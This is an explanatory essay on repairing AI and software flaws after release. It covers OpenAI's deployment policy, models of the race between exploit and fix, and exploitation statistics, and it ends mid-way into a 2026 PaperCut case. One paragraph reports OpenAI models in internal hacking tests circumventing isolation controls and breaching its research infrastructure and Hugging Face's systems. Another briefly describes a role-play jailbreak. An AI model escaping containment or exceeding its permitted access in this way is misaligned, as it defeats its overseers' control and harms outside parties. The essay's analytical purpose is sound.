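# Can AI failures still be fixed after release when flaws are exploited within hours?

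## What it means to release an AI system and correct it afterwards

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone knows all the ways the systems can fail. They test a system, open it to users, watch what goes wrong and repair it. Deploy-then-fix is the strategy of relying on these repairs, as well as on testing before release, to keep failures tolerable. It works only if the repairs come soon enough.

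In 2026 that condition became harder to take for granted, because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws themselves. Astra, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can discover previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. Given suitable tools and access, it needs no human to direct each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The same ability helps people who repair software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence. OpenAI has also needed time for its own safeguards to catch up with its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models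 for two weeks that summer while it made its research environments more secure. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

### A flaw on its way to repair

A correction loop is the series of steps that repairs a flaw. Someone detects the flaw, judges its severity, builds a fix, tests it and applies it everywhere the flaw exists. Software security teams followed these steps long before AI companies did, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

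In the working definition used by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, a vulnerability is "an undesirable, exploitable, and likely unintended feature" of software or hardware that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A patch is corrected code that the maker sends out to close the vulnerability.

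Suppose a firm sells a booking program that clinics install on their own servers. Every appointment has a web address that ends in a number, and the program never checks who is opening the address. A patient who changes 4051 to 4052 in the address sees a stranger's appointment. The missing check is the vulnerability, and a short script that runs through all the numbers and saves the results would be an exploit.

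The patient mistypes the number, notices the wrong name and writes to the firm. This is detection, and reporting the flaw matters as much as noticing it, because the firm can't act on a flaw nobody reports. An engineer at the firm repeats the error, finds that it exposes appointments at every clinic without a password, and judges the flaw severe enough to drop other work. The engineer spends an afternoon building the fix, an extra line of code that checks that the person asking owns the appointment. Testing shows that the new line also locks out receptionists, who have to see everybody's appointments, so the engineer rewrites it. The firm then publishes the patch.

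The clinics are still exposed after the firm repairs the product. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, meaning a particular installed copy. A clinic whose administrator is on holiday keeps running the old copy until somebody installs the patch. The loop takes as long as all its steps together, so a fix that an engineer writes in an afternoon does little good if detection took a year or if half the clinics never install it.

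The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack*, defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Usage of "zero-day" varies enough that CERT/CC avoids the term. For questions of timing, the useful meaning is a flaw that someone exploits before the system's maker has a fix.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

AI developers use the term "iterative deployment" for a wider policy of releasing systems in steps and using what they learn from each to improve the next. A developer could follow this policy without relying on repairs after release, by holding back every system until it looked safe. In practice, iterative deployment and repair after release go together, and OpenAI came to adopt both through its experience with a model that it at first declined to publish.

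In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version over "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the uses the company feared. OpenAI first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 1.5 billion in the full model. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI called this staged release, and its purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage.

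Outside partners studied GPT-2 between its staged releases. Six months after announcing the model, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could retrain the model to write propaganda. When the Cornell team compared the two largest versions, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, which it did nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

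Staged release let OpenAI stop before the next stage, but anyone could download the versions already published, and OpenAI could not repair or recall those copies. In June 2020 it began to offer its next large model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface that lets outside developers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. OpenAI could then watch for misuse, cut off a customer's access and change a safeguard for everyone.

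By 2025 OpenAI had changed its view of its early caution. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across almost all mental tasks, might arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden leap, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution", which OpenAI wrote was its approach to GPT-2. If AGI is one point in a continuous series of systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI had adopted the second view and concluded that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

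Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, disputed this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy. The 2019 posts support him, since they describe releasing in stages and studying each stage before the next. His other complaint, about the burden of proof, is more relevant to deploy-then-fix. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Relying on later repairs looks reasonable if release is the default and doubters must prove harm, but much less so if the developer must first show that it could repair the likely failures in time.

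### The reasons for learning from release

OpenAI's best-supported reason for releasing systems and correcting them afterwards is that testing cannot reveal how people will really use them. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). Its experience with GPT-3, described in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), gives this claim some support. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation. Past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then indicated that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk. It also stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than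 disinformation, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Neither of these uses had featured prominently in its first risk assessments.

According to the 2022 account, OpenAI also took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject. In the correction loop, it had detected the problem but was delayed in judging it.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI drew the same lesson about the limits of testing after pausing a long-running model that was in limited internal use. The argument supports putting a system to real work under observation, but because this model was being used internally, it does not show that the work must always come from the public.

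The company's next reason is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) says a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides, and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". In 2019 the company had given the same need for time as a reason to withhold GPT-2. I think the two positions are compatible only up to a point for any new technology. Withholding a system gives people time before a capability spreads, while releasing it gives them something concrete to respond to, and neither helps much if a far stronger system follows within weeks.

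The remaining reason is that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. These lessons apply only as far as the next system resembles the last. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that as models grow smarter, people place them in situations less like those of their training, and developers struggle to be sure how the models will act there. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

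OpenAI has never presented the policy as unconditional. In its 2023 plan, it wanted to deploy weaker systems early to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, but said it would significantly change course if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. In 2025 it said that instead of releasing a model openly, it might confine it to a restricted environment, limit it to trusted users, or publish tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. Neither document gives a threshold for changing course, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets criteria for individual releases.

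### Who exploits the flaw

OpenAI's 2025 statement sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. When considering the speed of repair, it is more useful to ask who turns a flaw into harm.

Sometimes a user causes the failure on purpose with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a message that impersonates a bank, then write it when the user asks for the same words as a line in a play. Of the ways an AI system can fail, this is the most like an ordinary software attack, because the user exploits a flaw and can share the method with others.

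A model can also harm people who use it as its developer intended, for example by confidently giving the wrong dose to someone who asks about a medicine. One of the definitions of a vulnerability that NIST lists covers weaknesses that an actor or event may "accidentally trigger" as well as those that someone exploits intentionally. Here, ordinary use triggers the weakness. The harm can begin with the first user because no attacker has to discover the flaw, and it may be hard to detect because the conversation looks like any other.

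In other cases the model itself takes the harmful action. In 2026, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its models for internal tests of hacking ability. It reported that the models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. This is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Such a model can exploit flaws in the systems around it before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as for external deployment.

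Pachocki expects the distinction between a malicious user and a misaligned model to become less clear as models gain more agency, since an agent ordered to do harm is likely to go beyond what its operator intended.

### What software security can measure

Software security has long records of how quickly attackers exploit flaws and vendors fix them, because the flaws often leave dated public records. Reporting a flaw in a product usually leads to a patch and an advisory or database entry, typically with an identifier such as a CVE number, from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Researchers can compare those dates with the date of the first known attack across many flaws. AI failures seldom leave such records. A model on its developer's servers resembles a cloud service, and CERT/CC notes that cloud operators can often fix a problem in place without disclosing it publicly. The known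 repair times for AI therefore come from fewer cases, and often from the developers' own accounts.

The security field also accepted long ago that some flaws will survive until release. CERT/CC considers it unlikely that careful design and early testing will ever eliminate them all, so it plans for finding some after release. Its stated goals, which don't require every fix to arrive before attackers exploit the flaw, are to limit attackers' advantage, reduce the number of vulnerable copies as quickly as possible and lessen the impact of attacks.

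Correcting an AI system after release is enough only while fixes usually arrive before unacceptable harm, a claim that evidence can test. How often fixes can be late depends on how severe the harm is. A developer can be late many times in fixing a chatbot that misstates a shop's opening hours, but not even once in fixing a model that helps someone cause mass deaths.

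## The window of exposure and the race between exploit and fix

A fix is late if someone exploits the flaw before the fix takes effect, and a patch announcement rarely gives enough dates to tell whether that happened. Suppose the firm behind the clinic booking program ships the version with the missing check on 1 March. A thief finds the flaw on 20 May. The patient who mistypes the number writes to the firm on 2 June. On 5 June the firm publishes a patch and an advisory describing the flaw. The thief runs a script against one clinic on 7 June, and that clinic's administrator, back from holiday, installs the patch on 12 June.

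Seven events in this history matter for timing: the flaw's introduction, its discovery by an attacker, its discovery by the defender, its public disclosure, its first exploitation, the release of a fix and the application of that fix. The firm can truthfully report that it released its patch two days before the first attack, but a thief still had access to the clinic's records for five days. The time to exploit was two days, counted from disclosure, and the time to fix was ten days, counted from the defender's discovery of the flaw until the clinic had applied the patch.

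CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates a fix that is ready from a fix in force, and public exploit code from observed attacks. These four events, plus the vendor and the public each learning of the flaw, make six, and CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 70 orders in which they can occur. In the best order, the fix is in force before the public learns of the flaw, exploit code circulates or any attack occurs. In the worst, attacks come first and the vendor's work comes last. If every event that could happen next were equally likely, the worst order would occur about once in 12 cases and the best about once in 384. So when defenders regularly finish first, luck is probably not the only reason.

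### Where the window opens and closes

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) named the window of exposure in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. His window opens as soon as the flaw exists in a product and closes when the user installs the patch. For the clinic, it lasted 103 days, from 1 March to 12 June.

The danger varied over those days, and Schneier divided the window into five phases to show why. At first nobody knows of the flaw, so nobody can exploit it. Then a few people know, which may be harmless or very dangerous depending on who they are. An announcement tells more people about the flaw, and an automatic attack tool then lets far more people exploit it. In the last phase the vendor issues a patch and the danger shrinks as people install it, though Schneier added in Crypto-Gram (2001) that it never returns to zero. He therefore cared more about the area under a curve of danger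 against time than about the window's length.

Defenders can reduce the area under the curve by limiting what attackers know, which lowers the curve, or by fixing flaws faster, which shortens it. Schneier doubted that anyone controlled either the spread of knowledge or the speed of repair. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, although a patch had been available for a year and a half.

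*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes the life cycle of a security flaw. A flaw is born once there is some chance that the product is in use outside internal testing. It dies when the number of systems open to it becomes insignificant, which may take years after the patch. The paper traces three flaws using intrusion reports that CERT/CC collected between 1996 and 1999. One was in phf, a directory-lookup script that came with two common web servers. Its discoverer disclosed the flaw in February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. A ready-made attack script appeared in June, reported intrusions rose sharply in August, and they continued until November 1998.

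For all three flaws, patches had been available for at least a month before victims reported intrusions. Defenders were therefore ahead of attackers in releasing a fix, but attackers broke into a great many machines before it was installed. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation of an attack, more than disclosure alone, set off widespread intrusions. They also warned that the counts understate the real number of intrusions because victims chose whether to report them.

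In *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues (2009) later moved the starting point to the day of public disclosure. They assembled records of more than 27,000 flaws and counted days from disclosure, using negative numbers for earlier events. On this timeline, the thief discovered the booking flaw on day −16, the patch came out on day 0, the attack came on day 2 and the installation on day 7. The risk before disclosure, between disclosure and patch, and between patch and installation can then be measured separately.

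Disclosure is a convenient day zero because it has a public date. Discovery usually doesn't, since criminals keep quiet about what they find. A researcher working from published records would date the booking flaw's discovery to the patient's letter, on day −3, and miss the thief's earlier discovery. For flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, Frei and colleagues could date 9,243 exploits and 3,593 patches from seven vendors, but had both dates for only 743 flaws. Their exploit dates are when attack code was published, which can be well before or after somebody uses it.

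### A simple model of the race

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the race between exploit and fix. The first exploitation happens at a random time after disclosure, with mean E, and a fix takes effect at a random time after disclosure, with mean F. The model assumes that the two times are independent and exponentially distributed, so however long either event has yet to happen, its chance of happening in the next minute stays the same.

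Let E be five days and F one day. In any given minute the fix is then five times as likely to arrive as the exploit, so out of every six races the exploit wins one on average. In general the exploit arrives at a rate of 1/E and the fix at a rate of 1/F, and the exploit's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate:

P(exploit first) = (1/E) / (1/E + 1/F) = F / (E + F)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by E × F gives the shorter form. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression, written in terms of rates, for the chance that an attacker finds a flaw before the defender does.

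Exploited time is the time from the first exploitation until the fix, and it is zero if the fix wins. When the exploit wins, the fix has yet to arrive. Because an exponential wait has no memory, the average remaining wait is still F, as if the repair had only just begun. Averaged over all flaws, including those with no exploited time, this gives:

Expected exploited time = F × F / (E + F) = F² / (E + F)

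With F held at one day, the results are as follows.

| Mean time to exploitation (E) | Chance that exploitation comes first | Average exploited time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 17% | 4 hours |
| 1 day | 50% | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 80% | about 19 hours |
| 1 hour | 96% | about 23 hours |
| close to zero | close to 100% | close to 24 hours |

If attackers cut the time they take to exploit a flaw from five days to six hours, a twentyfold speedup, the average exploited time increases less than fivefold. Even with instant exploitation, the average can't exceed F, the time the repair takes. The four-hour average in the top row combines very different cases, since five flaws in six have no exploited time and the rest average a full day.

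Faster repair helps most, proportionally, when fixes already tend to arrive before exploits. If E is five days, cutting F from a day to half a day lowers the chance that exploitation comes first from 17% to 9%, and exploited time from four hours to just over one. If E is six hours, the same cut lowers the chance only from 80% to 67%, though it still reduces exploited time from 19 hours to eight.

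Random variation in repair and exploit times also affects exposure. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, defines the exposure window as the repair time minus the time attackers need for a reliable exploit, or zero if that is negative. If repair always takes one day and a reliable exploit always takes five, there is no exposure. But if those times are only averages, attackers still finish first in one case out of six.

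At this setting, the chance that the fix wins all ten of ten independent races is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, so the chance that attackers exploit at least one of the ten flaws first is about 84%.

### Harm that grows and harm that is final

Whether 84% is tolerable depends on how much harm an exploitation does. Suppose the thief reads appointments one by one, so that each hour of exploited time does a fixed amount of harm, h. The expected harm per flaw is h × F²/(E + F), which can never exceed h × F. If attackers go from taking five days to exploiting flaws instantly, the expected harm rises from four hours' worth to 24. That is a serious increase, but correction still works, because every hour the firm takes off its repair time reduces the harm.

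Harm from software flaws often builds up over time. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) fitted a single formula to the incidents from phf and the two other flaws. In this formula, the cumulative number of incidents depends on the time since exploitation began.

Harm needn't build up at a steady rate. In the model of Cosandal and colleagues, each active attacker draws in others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially until the defender has found and patched the flaw. In one worked case, attackers multiply at a net rate of 0.15 per unit of time, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and the average is 34 exploits per flaw. If attackers multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws, or faster than it works through its queue of patches, the average becomes infinite, because the damage from a long delay grows faster than its probability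 shrinks. The infinite average comes from a few flaws that stay open for a very long time, though each still suffers a finite number of attacks. It disappears in a variant of the model where attackers lose interest. Even so, "bounded" harm needs a limit on how fast it can spread as well as on how much damage is done per hour.

Other harm is complete almost as soon as it starts. A script might copy all 40,000 appointments in 20 minutes, and a patch four hours later would protect only the appointments people made afterwards. If such a theft costs a fixed amount L, the expected loss is L × F/(E + F). This loss doesn't depend on how long the flaw is exploited, so a repair helps only if it comes before the exploit. The firm may still be able to accept the loss. It can compare L with the cost of repairing faster or releasing later, and keep operating while paying for the occasional theft.

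A later fix can't undo the harm if a single exploitation is ruinous, meaning that the loss is beyond recovery. The average loss over many flaws is then a poor guide, because a ruinous loss may leave nobody to face the later ones. The risk should instead be judged by the probability of surviving every flaw, regardless of how long any exploitation lasts. If each flaw independently has a one-in-six chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving ten is 16%.

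Making ruin unlikely requires extremely short repair times. To keep the chance of even one loss across ten flaws at 1%, the chance per flaw has to be about 0.1%. If attackers take five days on average, the fix has to be in force within about seven minutes of disclosure on average. If they take six hours, the limit is about 22 seconds. No team writes, tests and installs a patch that fast. When harm grows steadily instead, the same one-day repair time allows at most a day of harm per flaw.

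### How real flaws depart from the model

Both clocks in the model start at disclosure, but a fix often exists by then. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came before disclosure in about 86% of the cases studied. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that in Maven, a system for sharing Java software packages, about 82% of flaws had a corrected release by the time the US National Vulnerability Database published them, counting both open and silent fixes. Users who install such a release before then are never exposed while the flaw is public. For everyone else, F is the time they take to install it.

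Attackers can also have a head start. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. If harm grows with the number of attacks, it is still reasonable to measure exposure from disclosure, because most of the harm comes afterwards. But this is the wrong starting point for ruinous harm, because a single unnoticed attack months earlier would have been enough to cause it.

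Exploits and fixes also affect each other's timing. Sometimes a vendor learns of a flaw only because somebody is already exploiting it. Exploitation then always comes before the fix, and the exploited time is the detection lag plus the whole repair time. Frei and colleagues noted that criminals also study patches to work out what they correct, so publishing a fix shortens E for everyone who hasn't installed it.

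The same staff may also have to repair many flaws. In Faghani's model, findings that arrive faster than an organisation can repair them form a backlog, so urgent flaws may wait behind minor ones. A break-in on one system can then spread to others that trust it. The 84% chance of losing at least one of ten races assumes that the races are independent, but shared delays link them. If all ten races always had the same outcome, the chance of losing any would fall back to the 17% for a single race, but the defender would then lose all ten at once. The average number of lost races is the same either way. Linked races are worse for a firm that can absorb one theft at a time, while independent races are worse if a single loss would be ruinous.

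The exponential shape is convenient but often wrong. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) examined open-source bug reports and a logistics company's security tickets and found that work arrived in bursts and repair times had heavy tails, meaning that a few repairs took far longer than the rest. The time until someone published an exploit was also skewed. Householder and colleagues, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found a median of two days and a mean of 91, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of about 63 days.

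A heavy tail in repair times can improve one of the model's two results and worsen the other. Suppose nine fixes in ten take two hours and the tenth takes nine and a quarter days, so the mean is still one day. If the time to exploitation is still exponentially distributed with a mean of five days, the chance that exploitation comes before the fix falls from 17% to about 10%, because most fixes are now very quick. But the average exploited time rises from four hours to about 12, almost all of it from the slow tenth of fixes. A defender who reports only the mean repair time would give the same figure in both cases.

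Most flaws may never attract an attacker, although the model assumes that every unfixed flaw eventually does. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws in a database of 418,263 CVE records, or roughly one in a hundred, though missing evidence doesn't prove that nobody attacked the rest. If only one flaw in a hundred draws attackers, the 17% chance of early exploitation applies to that one, and the chance for a randomly chosen flaw is under 0.2%. The chance of at least one early exploitation across ten flaws then falls from 84% to less than 2%, but across a thousand flaws it is still 81%. The low rate of attacks therefore helps the maker of one small program much more than an organisation that runs thousands of programs. This benefit also depends on attackers' effort staying scarce.

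Finally, the fix has to work and reach every copy. CERT/CC concedes that treating deployment as a single event is a simplification, since each installed copy has its own history. Suppose ten clinics each install the patch after a separate random wait averaging one day, while the first exploit takes five days on average. When the exploit arrives, an average of one clinic in six is still unpatched, but the chance that at least one of the ten is unpatched is about 43%.

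A patch may also fail to close the flaw. If one in four patches fails, and the firm notices at once and starts again, the average repair takes one and a third days. The chance that the flaw is exploited before it is fixed rises from 17% to 21%, and the average time it is open to attackers who know how to exploit it rises from four hours to nearly seven. If nobody notices the failure, the window stays open until an attack or another report reveals it.

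## How quickly software flaws are exploited and repaired

Whether a flaw is fixed before it is exploited depends on how quickly attackers and defenders act, and security companies have published more about the attackers' speed. The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Its mean time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. The mean was −1 day for 2024, and Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released, by an average of a week in the 2025 estimate.

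A patch that arrives after the first attack can still protect nearly everyone, so a figure of −7 days doesn't mean that patches come too late to help. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This is a fair description of the flaws that Mandiant tracks, but those flaws are a small and unusual group.

### What a negative mean can hide

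A few flaws exploited long before their patches can make the mean time to exploit negative, even if most flaws are exploited after the patch. Suppose attackers start exploiting three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven others 20 days after it. The mean time to exploit is then −4 days.

Mandiant's data for 2023 show the opposite pattern. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, posted by a Google community manager (matthewnichols, 2024), reports that of 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year, attackers used 97 (70%) as zero-days and the other 41 only after a patch was available. It adds that zero-days had been the majority in past analyses too. Attackers were therefore already exploiting most flaws in this group before a patch was available in 2023, when the mean was still plus five days, and the mean dropped below zero only a year later.

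Other companies measure the speed of exploitation differently. VulnCheck, a US firm that keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws, reports the share that attackers were already exploiting on or before the day of publication. That share was about 27% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Over the same three years, Mandiant's mean fell by 12 days. A share counts each flaw once, so an attack that began a year before publication affects it no more than one that began the same day. VulnCheck's figures suggest that early exploitation became only slightly more common, a much smaller change than the fall in Mandiant's mean. Secondary reports sometimes attribute VulnCheck's percentages to Mandiant, although the two companies count different flaws from different starting points.

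The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. CISA lists a flaw some time after the attack that prompted the entry, so the median would also fall if CISA processed its evidence faster while attackers kept the same pace. But a few extreme cases can't pull a median down, so it is a useful check on Mandiant's mean, which also fell.

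### How far the figures can be trusted

All three series include only flaws that are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck put that share at about 1.4% in 2026, close to the one in a hundred that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found. A time to exploit of −7 days therefore applies to the one or two flaws in a hundred that attackers choose, not to the typical flaw in a month's patches. System administrators often can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

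The number of attacks can grow even when only a small share of flaws is exploited. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

The mix of flaws affects the mean time to exploitation as much as the attackers' speed does. If attackers had exploited each of the 97 zero-days of 2023 ten days before its patch, they would have had to exploit the other 41 flaws an average of about 40 days after the patch to produce an overall mean of five days after. If the zero-days' share then rose from 70% to 80% and both timings stayed the same, the mean would drop to about zero, even though nobody had exploited a patched flaw any faster.

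It is hard to tell whether this happened. Google counted 63 exploited zero-days in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). The number fell in 2024, the year the mean turned negative, so a rise in the number of zero-days can't explain that change, though their share of all exploited flaws may have grown. Better detection could also play a part, because defenders who get better at spotting early attacks will record more negative numbers even if attackers change nothing. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* offers better detection as one possible reason for the prominence of zero-days in the 2023 data.

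Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it will once late cases are counted. If a maker patches a flaw in December 2025 and attackers first use it the following summer, that flaw can't appear in a report published in the spring. For flaws from 2018, such late cases have had years to appear. If 100 flaws have a mean of −7 days, adding five that attackers first exploit 180 days after the patch raises the mean to about +2. Mandiant calls its 2025 figure an estimate, and it is sensible to expect some upward revision.

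Missing dates, by contrast, make exploitation look slower than it was. Companies often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter, so CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that the 2023 figures should be considered conservative. Some starting dates can't be recovered. Kutscher writes that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a piece of espionage software, stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. The record of the first break-in is gone by the time investigators arrive, and the earliest attack they can prove may have happened months after it.

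These errors don't cancel neatly, so the true mean for 2025 can't be determined from the published figures. The downward trend is more certain than the exact value. Mandiant's figure fell from 63 days to around zero, which is too large a drop to dismiss as a late-reporting effect, and Rapid7's median also fell, on different data. Claims that attackers have sped up by an exact number of days since last year deserve much less trust.

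AI also did not cause most of the long fall in the mean, which had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023. Attackers were often exploiting flaws before they were patched, even when AI agents could not yet do the work for them. In Mandiant's judgement, even 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

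### Making a patch and installing it

Published repair times often cover only the making of a patch or only its installation.

In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Three years earlier, the average was about 80 days. These makers were working to a deadline, because Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. Makers can move much faster when an attack is already under way, and much more slowly when they misjudge the danger. Researchers found bugs in 2024 in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, that stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). Judging those bugs to be less severe was reasonable until somebody with better tools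 tried again to exploit them.

Installing patches is slower still. In October 2026 Moody's, the credit rating company, put the median repair time for exploited flaws at 87 days. Verizon's data breach report for 2024 found that, once a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on CISA's list, and about 8% were still open after a year. CISA, a government agency, had publicly named these flaws as being in use by attackers, so organisations can't easily blame the delay on not knowing the danger.

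These figures are more worrying than the negative mean when compared with how quickly attackers act. For the 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers exploited only after a patch was released, exploitation was most likely to begin within a month of the patch and nearly always began within six months, Help Net Security reports. An organisation that takes 55 or 87 days to install a patch will therefore often still be vulnerable when attacks begin, even if the maker released the patch first.

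Long median repair times may overstate the danger a little. An administrator with limited time can repair the servers that face the internet and leave the rest, which will then raise the median. Administrators can also protect a system temporarily without repairing it, by taking it offline or putting a filter in front of it.

A patch keeps new intruders out but does not remove those already inside, a limit that time to fix does not capture. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been in the network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, compared with 25 for those that learned of it from outsiders. Criminals are also exploiting break-ins sooner. When one group gains entry and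 passes it to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in.

An organisation can install a patch promptly by ordinary standards and still have an intruder in its systems. Fully correcting the problem has to include looking for anyone who got in before the patch, and a company that reports only its patching speed leaves out that search.

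### What a patch tells an attacker

Criminals study patches, as Frei and colleagues noted, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows roughly where the flaw is. Turning that clue into an attack used to take rare skill and much patience, which gave users some protection. Attackers could wait for somebody to publish working attack code, but the 2023 data suggest that they didn't depend on it. Mandiant's analysts found no consistent relation between the release of such code and the start of attacks. Whether a capable attacker thought the flaw was worth the effort presumably mattered more, and AI reduces that effort.

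AI may also let attackers find a flaw without seeing the patch. An open-source maintainer quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) found that AI agents could locate a flaw when told only "roughly what it was about". The maintainer could have exploited it well before the public patch. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, and a maintainer knows the code better than most attackers would. Even so, it is a serious problem for open-source projects, where volunteers discuss and write repairs where outsiders can often read them.

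Security teams normally deal with this problem through an embargo. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and everyone keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Schneier also quotes, thinks discovery at this speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, each additional person told adds to the risk, but telling fewer people means fewer systems have the patch when the flaw becomes public. A shorter embargo leaves less time for leaks but also less time for testing, and a hurried patch may fail or break something else.

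In one case from the second half of 2026, an attacker used AI to develop an attack from a published patch and broke into hundreds of organisations. In another case from the same period, attempts began before the patch was public, but the mass break-ins that many people expected had not come by the end of the month.

### PaperCut, August and September 2026

PaperCut makes software that schools, libraries and companies use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws in versions that customers run on their own servers. Attackers were already using the flaws by then, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, so the time to exploit was negative by Mandiant's measure.

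Most of the known damage came from an attacker who started later. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed the campaign almost to the minute. The attacker was probably a Russian speaker and used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

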